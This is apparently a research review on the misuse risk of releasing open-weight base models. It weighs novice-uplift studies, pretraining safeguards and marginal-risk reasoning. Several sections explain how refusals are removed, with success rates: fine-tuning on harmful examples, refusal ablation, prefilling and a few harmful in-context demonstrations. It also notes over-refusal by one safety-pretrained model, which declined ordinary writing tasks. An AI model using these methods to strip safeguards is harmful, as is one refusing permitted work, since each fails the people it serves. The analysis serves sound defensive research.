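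Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI still got further through most of the procedures. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

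So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a sizeable advantage).

Tests on a computer gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that many participants didn't use the models as well as they could have.

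The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model can fully answer a written problem, but growing cells also takes manual skill, equipment and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. High scores for a model's written answers, like those in Wang and colleagues' study, are therefore weak evidence that a novice could carry out a difficult physical procedure. They are better evidence that someone could do harm with text or code.

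Both studies used models available in mid-2025, none of them base models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, anyone can now download a model about as capable as the ones tested, and the laboratory result may understate how much current models can help a novice.

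### Removing the refusals of a chat model

The other route starts from the safety-trained version. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and tested it after every two weight updates.

| Updates | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Six updates were enough to make the chat model more compliant than its base version, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests.

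One would expect this speed if safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The harmful examples produced the largest errors at those tokens, and therefore the largest corrections.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured what chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 could still do after their refusals were removed. They removed the refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by *refusal ablation*, which edits the weights to remove the refusal direction permanently and requires no training.

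They then measured compliance by asking open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks and having an automatic judge decide whether the model helped. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on related subjects whose questions are harmless in themselves. They multiplied the two scores to estimate what they call *effective dangerous capabilities*. The *safety gap* is how much this product changes when the safeguards are removed. The table gives the results for biology.

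| Llama 3 chat model | Knowledge | Compliance, original | Compliance, after fine-tuning | Compliance, after ablation | Product, original | Highest product after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | – | 0.03 | 0.68 |

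The knowledge scores are for the original models, and removing the refusals changed them by at most one percentage point. The researchers could not produce a good ablated version of the 405B model, so its last figure comes from fine-tuning and probably understates what is possible.

The gap grows with model size because compliance and accuracy both increase, and the product combines the two increases into one number. Between 1B and 70B, ablation became about 1.5 times as effective at producing compliance, and accuracy also rose by a factor of about 1.5. Only the rise in accuracy means that the larger model knows more. Random guessing would score 25% on a four-choice test, so the smallest model's 57% accuracy overstates its knowledge, and the real difference between small and large models is wider than the product suggests.

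On 100 harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the 8B model's quality score from 93% to 70%, while ablation lowered it only to 92%. Fine-tuning lowered the largest model's score less, from 97% to 92%. A multiple-choice test would have missed this damage, because the model's knowledge was intact and only its written answers were worse.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. After Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on 1,000 conversations containing only safe replies, many of them refusals, it complied with 86% of the dangerous biology questions. Some chat models comply often even without modification. The original Qwen2.5-7B complied with 43% of the biology questions.

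The product is a rough proxy. A model may know the answers to harmless questions on a subject and still be unable to plan an attack, and its compliance with dangerous questions does not show that its answers are accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this and chose not to publish a test with correct answers to dangerous questions. They also did not test base models.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing the model's general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with specialist staff, data and millions of dollars' worth of computing,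 but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and letting the model browse the web. The resulting model performed slightly better than other open-weight models and generally worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training for hacking added little because the original model had never refused those test questions. For an already capable model, removing refusals may give an attacker much of what a more expensive training programme would.

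Many people don't have to fine-tune a model themselves, because Casper and colleagues report that others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers rarely measure the effect of such fine-tuning in advance. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

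### How much the base version adds

When the chat version is also available, releasing the base version adds little for people seeking harmful answers. Ablation made most of the Llama and Qwen chat models above 3 billion parameters comply with at least 98% of dangerous questions, with almost no loss of knowledge or quality. The modified models still follow instructions and hold a conversation, so they need no demonstrations. People who can't modify a model can download one that somebody else has modified, or prefill the start of an unmodified model's answer.

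The base version saves some effort because it requires only a few examples, with no training or editing of weights, and Wang and colleagues stress that almost anyone could do this. But running a large model takes the same hardware either way, and the user still has to find or write the examples. The only direct comparison in these studies favoured the base models, but it used a fine-tuning method that left the chat models still refusing many requests. A fair test would compare a current base model with an ablated chat version on questions with checkable answers.

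Releasing a base model matters much more when the chat version is available only through a company's own service, where the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The base weights give people most of the underlying knowledge with none of those checks, and Wang and colleagues found that the lack of instruction training is not much of an obstacle. The holder still lacks whatever the later training added, such as reliability in long conversations and practice in using tools. They can recover some of this by fine-tuning the model on harmless answers. In An and colleagues' experiment, this produced an assistant that refused only a minority of harmful requests.

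The base version would also matter more if the chat version's refusals were hard to remove. Researchers have developed training methods meant to make them so, but Casper and colleagues report that in tests by outside researchers, even the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They add that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If these methods improve, a developer who applies them only to the chat version but also publishes the base version will leave an easy way around them.

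## Safeguards built into the base model itself

A safeguard survives the release of a base model only if it is part of the weights, since whoever downloads the model can switch off everything else. The developer also can't replace copies that people have already downloaded. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make undoing it take a lot of resources.

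A developer can try to make the model less likely to produce harmful text, or can keep dangerous knowledge out of it so that its answers are useless even when it complies. Researchers have tested both approaches during pretraining, with very different results.

### Changing what the model reads

*Safety Pretraining* tried to change the inclinations of SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, through its training text. GPT-4o-mini first rated a sample of web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the ratings to train a small classifier. Qwen2.5-7B also rated the pages. Each page got the higher of the two scores because the researchers preferred false alarms to missed harm.

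Pages that scored 0 stayed unchanged. A Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm instead of spreading it, in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. In one case, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child who had seen the picture. The rewritten text totaled about 100 billion tokens.

The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, explains why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so the refusals didn't all come from an assistant. They also had a model turn the dialogues into "moral education" articles about the ethics of the behaviour.

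Finally, they marked harmful text with a *harmfulness tag*, a special token inserted at random positions until it made up 5% of the text. They never put it in safe text, so the model learned to predict the tag when the surrounding text was harmful. *Safe Beam Search* uses this during generation. The software extends several candidate answers at once and checks how probable the tag is as the next token of each. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the remaining candidates. The model thus helps detect harm in its own output, but someone with the weights can generate text without this search.

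On jb-completions, the test of unfinished harmful passages, attacks on the base model succeeded 11% of the time after safety pretraining and 44% after standard pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which brought both rates close to zero. A difference reappeared after further training on harmless school mathematics problems. The table shows what each addition to the pretraining data contributed.

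| Pretraining data | Attack success after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tags added | About 8% |

Removing harmful pages without replacing them made the model less safe. The researchers think the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The timing of the tags also mattered. When the researchers introduced them only during instruction training, the rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

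### Teaching the model to check its own text

Li and colleagues trained a model, also with 1.7 billion parameters, to assess the safety of its own text at regular intervals. They divided 100 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of at most 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one. After each segment they inserted a *safety reflection*, a short note on whether the preceding text was safe and, if not, in what way it was unsafe. They followed each unsafe verdict with the token that ends a document, so the model learned to stop there. They then trained the model as an assistant on conversations containing the same kind of notes.

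SafeLM's tags appear at random positions and may come before the harmful passage they mark. A reflection always comes just after the text it evaluates, so it can interrupt a harmful answer without a special search method.

Li and colleagues measured attack success in two ways. The *non-refusal rate* is the share of replies that contain no stock refusal phrase. The *unsafe compliance rate* is the share that another model, GPT-5.4-mini, classified as complying with the request.

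Direct requests almost never succeeded on the model with reflections, on SafeLM, or on a comparison model with ordinary pretraining and safety training. The models differed more under two prompt attacks, one that added an automatically optimized suffix to the request and one that prefilled the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. Both attacks often succeeded on SafeLM and the comparison model. The next table shows how the results depended on when Li and colleagues introduced the reflections.

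| Reflections used in | Suffix, non-refusal | Suffix, unsafe compliance | Prefilling, non-refusal | Prefilling, unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 89.9% | 21.2% | 91.9% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 89.4% | 22.4% | 91.1% | 65.5% |
| Assistant training only | 17.2% | 4.9% | 31.2% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 7.9% | 2.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% |

The two measures can differ widely. Nine times out of ten, the suffix stopped the ordinary model from refusing, but only about a fifth of the model's replies were harmful.

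Reflections in pretraining alone gave almost no protection once the model had gone through ordinary assistant training. This is the most important result for released base models, because someone who downloads such a model and trains it on normal conversations would unintentionally remove the safeguard.

Before that training, the reflections did lower the base model's attack success rate, from 9.9% to 2.9% on the collection of unfinished passages from *Safety Pretraining*. SafeLM scored 11% on the same collection, but the ordinary base model in its study scored 44%, so the lower final rate doesn't show that reflections work better than SafeLM's method. Li and colleagues' ordinary base model may have

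scored lower because it was trained on about a sixth as much text as SafeLM, and a weaker model may write fewer usable answers, harmful or not.

The fine-tuning results depend on who controls the process. Li and colleagues first assumed that a company runs the model and lets customers fine-tune it, but mixes about 30 of its own training examples into each customer's data and starts every reply with the token that opens a reflection. The model with reflections then had an unsafe compliance rate of 0% after training on mathematics and 7% after training on harmful answers. SafeLM and the comparison model both exceeded 75% after the harmful training. Someone with the weights has no reason to take either of the company's precautions, and without them the model with reflections reached 20.75% after the mathematics training and 79.5% after the harmful training.

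### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology relevant to bioweapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only how the data was filtered.

They had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialized data. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share of documents dropped there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

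O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test on weapons-related subjects. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%.

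Guessing accounts for much of these scores. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, the unfiltered model could answer 24% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered ones could answer 12% or 13%. In a harder version of the test, in which the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models scored at about chance.

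The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two methods worked about equally well until somebody tampered with the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subjects, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after pretraining could withstand.

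The likely reason is that training after pretraining hides knowledge that the model still has, so an attacker only needs to uncover it. If the pretraining data was filtered, the attacker has to teach the model the subject. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

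That makes misuse harder but does not prevent it. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and they expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP reports that its datasets and tests, which cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000.

### Finer filters and active suppression

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. Dropping a whole document because of a few sentences wastes useful text, and a document that passes the filter may still contain dangerous details. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

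The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The gap widened as the models grew. Removing tokens also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

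Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents and also used some of the removed ones to push the model away from medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{med}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{med}}$ is the model's prediction error on medical text, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to reduce the error, and this step adds it.

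They then fine-tuned the models on articles from PubMed, a medical database, until the models predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
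| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the larger model about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did. The token amounts are still small, since 0.10 million tokens is roughly the length of a novel.

This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models withstood 300 million tokens. The two studies measured recovery differently, which probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer multiple-choice questions. The *DETER* figures are therefore useful for comparing safeguards, but not for estimating how much text an attacker would need to restore a dangerous ability.

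### How the safeguards hold up against prompting

Both kinds of safeguard remain when somebody deletes the safety prompt. They differ in what happens when that person writes a new context.

Context can outweigh an inclination built into the base model. Safety pretraining lowered the base model's attack success rate from 44% to 11%, which divides the odds of a harmful continuation by about 6.4. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the second to fifth harmful demonstrations each multiplied the odds of success on Vicuna by about 1.8, so three of them would nearly cancel a reduction that large. This comparison is rough because the models and tests were different.

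O'Brien and colleagues tested demonstrations on two instruction-trained models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to the demonstrations and only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. A model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with fraud from many documents, so plenty remain after the worst pages are removed. Precise scientific knowledge usually comes from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why filtering works for knowledge but not for inclinations. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering seems to work better against help with weapons than against offensive text.

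Prompting cannot bring out knowledge that the model lacks, whether through demonstrations, a prefilled opening or a change of document. The model may still continue an unfinished manual confidently, but the content will often be wrong. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were fluent but false, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

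However, the context can supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the context. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the context.

The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which limits the extra danger. This is less reassuring for a more capable model, which might explain a difficult paper or combine findings from several. Multiple-choice questions about a single abstract don't measure that kind of help.

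### What the safeguards cost

SafeLM's training data had almost no effect on the average score across nine standard tests (42.9%, against 42.8% for ordinary web text), although the score on school mathematics fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. *Safety Pretraining* found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. However, Li and colleagues found a clear problem on more ordinary requests, with SafeLM refusing to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare or help with an advertisement for diapers. It scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, against 27% for the comparison model and 28% for the model with reflections.

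Filtering out knowledge of a subject has little effect on a model's performance in other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test of general knowledge and the unfiltered one 45.7%, with no consistent loss on other tests. The loss mainly affects people with legitimate reasons to ask about the filtered subject, such as virologists and vaccine developers. Performance in neighbouring fields can also drop. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression reduced performance in biology somewhat more than document filtering did, though much less than it reduced performance in medicine.

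Researchers can recover some of what filtering removes by giving the model the papers they are working with, since filtered models can use information in the prompt. This won't help much with work that depends on broad background knowledge.

A developer may also have to remove a lot of harmless text to prevent one kind of misuse. Li and colleagues showed this with small models trained on invented facts about drugs and their effects. The only requests they defined as harmful were those asking for a drug that would cause a given injury. After they removed every text that answered such requests, 30.6% of prefilling attacks still succeeded, because the models could work backwards from ordinary statements about side effects. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated successful attacks, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

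Computer security may pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the skills for finding and fixing a vulnerability overlap with those for exploiting it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

### Evidence at the scale of current models

None of these experiments used a model comparable to the leading open-weight models, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Li and colleagues tested reflections in models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the benefit against prompt attacks persisted at that size. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* are the largest, but they are weak for their size. The unfiltered one got 43.2% on the WMDP biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 64.6%. It may be harder to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model that would otherwise learn much more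 from its training.

Several results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Besides the two medical studies, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found this in models trained on protein sequences, with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but not others, and larger models tended to be affected more.

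However, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining computation, to recover what filtering had removed. A larger model may also learn more from each dangerous document the filter misses, and would then need a stricter filter.

In the only result from a widely used open-weight model, OpenAI's researchers found a form of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, who suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

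## What this means for releasing base models

When a developer considers publishing a base model, the available safety results often come from the chat version trained from it. Refusal tests on the chat version don't describe what the developer would release, because people can prompt the base model into a capable assistant that nobody has trained to refuse harmful requests.

The conclusion is right, but it applies to chat models too, and the two steps leading to it are only partly true.

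### How well the argument holds

Prompting a base model works best when one good answer among several attempts is enough. With 20 attempts at each question, base models beat their chat versions in most of Munjal and colleagues' comparisons on clinical calculations. Long tasks are harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. For example, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1 (Amazon, 2026), can explore a problem, check its own work and stop when it has finished. A few examples in a prompt can show a base model what such work looks like, but they probably can't replace the training behind it.

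How much this matters depends on the kind of misuse. A base model can write a fraudulent advertisement, which is a single piece of text, but a program that breaks into a network by trying one approach after another needs much of what the later training provides. Someone who has the weights could do that training themselves, but it takes far more skill than writing a prompt.

A prompted base model may refuse harmful requests even though its developer gave it no safety training. In one test, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B refused almost as many harmful requests as its chat version. Such a model still needs separate treatment because the test put each request to it directly, whereas a person with the weights can write any context they like. Llama-2-70B refused nearly everything when given a safety prompt, but obeyed most requests after Wang and colleagues replaced the prompt's examples with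 three harmful ones. Nobody seems to have published the same test on a base model that refuses as readily as Qwen3.5-9B, so it is unclear whether it would keep refusing.

Editing a chat model's weights can remove almost all of its refusals, so refusal tests also fail to describe what a developer releases when it publishes those weights. This weakens the idea that base weights are much more dangerous than chat weights, because the main difference is the effort an attacker saves by not having to remove the refusals.

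*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four groups of people who might misuse a released model. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on one machine, professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it, and the fourth group has resources comparable to the original developer's. Base models are easier for ordinary users to misuse, because these users can't remove a chat model's refusals without help but can paste three examples into a base model's context. This difference may not last long, since Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can download a chat model once a more capable group has stripped its safeguards and republished it.

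### Marginal risk in four cases

Whether a release is acceptable depends partly on what people can already get elsewhere. The *marginal risk* of a release is the amount by which it increases the risk to society beyond the risk from existing models and other technology. If $H(A)$ is the harm to be expected when people have access to a set of tools $A$, the marginal risk of releasing a model $m$ is

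$$H(A \cup \{m\}) - H(A).$$

For a developer with a base model $b$ and a chat version $c$, the risk of releasing both splits into two parts:

$$H(A \cup \{b,c\}) - H(A) = \big[H(A \cup \{c\}) - H(A)\big] + \big[H(A \cup \{b,c\}) - H(A \cup \{c\})\big].$$

The first bracket is the risk from the chat version, and the second is the risk the base version adds. If an attacker can do much the same with either model, the second bracket is close to zero. But the formula also works with $b$ and $c$ exchanged, so whichever model is released second will appear to add almost no risk. A developer who assesses the base model only after deciding to publish the chat version will therefore find little marginal risk. That finding may be correct, but it is not evidence that the base model would be safe to release by itself.

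| What the developer publishes | What an attacker gains | What the risk mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No weights, though misuse of the company's service remains possible | Filters, monitoring and protection against theft |
| Chat version only | Nearly all of the model's abilities, after removing its refusals | How hard the refusals are to remove |
| Base version only | Most of the knowledge, with no trained refusals, but less skill at long tasks | What the model learned in pretraining and how much later training would have added |
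| Both | Little more than with the chat version alone | Whether the chat version has durable safeguards that the base version lacks |

Publishing only the base version creates the widest gap between the chat model's test results and what people can download. Keeping both versions private avoids this, but the weights could still be stolen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

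The baseline $A$ changes quickly. On a set of programming tasks that Amazon keeps out of its training data, Ergo scored 65.4%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the previous generation of closed models, scored 55.3% and 40.8%. Now that anyone can download a model like Ergo, the Llama-2 models that Wang and colleagues tested add very little risk, however readily they answer. Releasing a base model as capable as the best closed models would add more.

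A closed model's filters and monitoring limit what an attacker can get from it, so a new open-weight model with the same benchmark scores may still give attackers more help. The relevant baseline is the help attackers can actually obtain, which is harder to measure than a model's score. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that results can mislead without a shared baseline, and that establishing one is often difficult.

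Small increases in expected harm also add up, even if no single release looks alarming. Suppose each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5% from its previous level. Together they raise it by 63%, since $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn of this effect, and Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each new model. For a base model, such a review would have to include the chat models that other people might build from it.

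### The case for publishing base models

Wang and colleagues ran the experiments that give the most direct evidence that base models can be misused through prompting, but they think developers should continue to publish these models. They argue that companies can adapt a base model to their own purposes without paying to train one from scratch, and that researchers need base models to develop better alignment methods because few can afford to produce their own.

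Releasing base models helps research considerably. Kissane and colleagues needed the base weights of LLaMA 1 to show that a model can refuse harmful requests even if its training data predates ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues needed the base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma to find that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Neither study could have been done with only a chat model accessed through a company's service.

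Outsiders can also use a base model to check what a developer says about its training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the documents released with new models often don't say how much data the developer filtered out. Outside researchers can test a base checkpoint to see how much knowledge of a subject remains, without later training hiding it. They still can't reproduce the training, which would also require the data and code.

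The benefits for adaptation are less specific to base models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention adapting open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and running them on a user's own machine to keep sensitive data there. A chat model can do most of this, but a base model is the better starting point for someone who doesn't want an assistant's habits, such as a researcher simulating ordinary people or a company with its own ideas about how an assistant should behave.

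Marginal benefit therefore matters as well as marginal risk. If the chat version is already public, the base version gives little extra help to people seeking harmful answers, but it may be very useful for research on how training changes a model. That is a good argument for publishing both. If neither version is public, the research benefit is just as large, but the developer has to weigh it against the whole risk of making the model's knowledge available.

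A developer can also give the base weights only to researchers it has vetted. This would preserve much of the research benefit and greatly reduce the number of people who could misuse or copy the model. It would disadvantage people without the right contacts or institution, and small companies that want to build products. Vetting also lets the developer choose its own critics, which weakens the case that access provides independent scrutiny.

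Wang and colleagues want safeguards that make these restrictions unnecessary. Such a safeguard should block attacks that use harmful demonstrations, preserve output quality, and change the base model as little as possible so that others can still adapt it. These aims conflict. Filtering the pretraining data is more durable than other safeguards, but it withholds knowledge that some legitimate users want. Training a model to ignore harmful demonstrations leaves that knowledge in place, but it turns the base model into a safety-trained one and may not survive further fine-tuning.

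### What developers publish

Several leading developers publish base versions alongside their chat models. Experiments comparing the two depend on this, and they also show which versions of at least some models are available.

| Developer | Model | Published versions |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-9B | Base and chat |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | Base and chat |
| Mistral | Ministral-3-8B | Base and chat |
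| Moonshot | Kimi-K2 | Base and chat |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Safety-trained only |

Size doesn't explain the difference, since Kimi-K2 has a trillion parameters and is far larger than either of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's previous open-weight language model, GPT-2, was a base model, but it came out in 2019, when language models could do much less.

Amazon calls Ergo an "agentic reasoning model", tags it as conversational on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and shows there how to use it in a chat format. The company says customers asked for control over their AI, either to run it on their own hardware or to customize it with their own data. A finished assistant meets both needs, so these reasons for open weights don't support publishing a base version.

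Amazon's comparison also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4 as open-weight models. The term applies whether people can download the base model, the finished assistant or both, so readers can't tell from it which versions are available.

Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk that people could misuse its abilities. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered wider access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice, though Z.AI co-wrote their framework and so is not a neutral judge. A developer could apply this approach to base models by publishing the base version last, or by giving it only to researchers until the developer knows more about how people misuse the chat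 version.

Developers differ in how much testing they report. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that as of July 2025, Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing, and Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Both companies may have changed their practice since. Özcan and colleagues argue more generally that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

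A licence that forbids harmful use does little to close this gap. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Tse and colleagues add that when somebody modifies a model and uploads it again, the new copy often lacks the original restrictions.

### Testing for the worst case

If refusal tests can't measure the risk of an open-weight release, a developer needs to test what a determined attacker could modify the model to do. In the best-known example, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it for biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. OpenAI then compared the result with other models and with its own threshold for "high" capability.

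Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that the fine-tuned versions did not reach that threshold. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which were already open-weight, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so could add to the biological capabilities available to attackers.

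The result of the comparison with R1 and K2 depends heavily on timing. If OpenAI had released the same model a year earlier, when nothing similar was available to download, its marginal risk would have been much larger. The comparison with a fixed threshold doesn't have this weakness, so a developer has good reason to make both comparisons.

A worst-case test of the chat version also provides substantial evidence about the base version, unlike a refusal test. The chat version contains most of what the base version learned, plus what later training added. If a well-funded team can't make the chat version dangerous, another team with the same budget probably can't do much better starting from the base version.

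There are exceptions. A developer may have used unlearning to suppress dangerous knowledge only in the chat version, leaving all of it in the base version. Later training can also make a model's answers less varied or reduce some of its abilities, which may be why some base models did better across 20 attempts. A developer who plans to publish a base model should test it directly as well, starting with harmful demonstrations because they take almost no effort to use.

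Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the safety gap, the difference between what a model does with its safeguards and without them. This gap can be very misleading for a base model, where the level of capability is what matters. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.00 for effective dangerous capabilities in biology with its refusals in place and at most 0.73 without them, a gap of 0.73. A hypothetical base model with the same knowledge (73%) that complied with 98% of requests from the start would score about 0.72 both before and after an attack, because it would have no safeguards to remove. Its safety gap would be zero, although it would be about as dangerous as the chat model without refusals.

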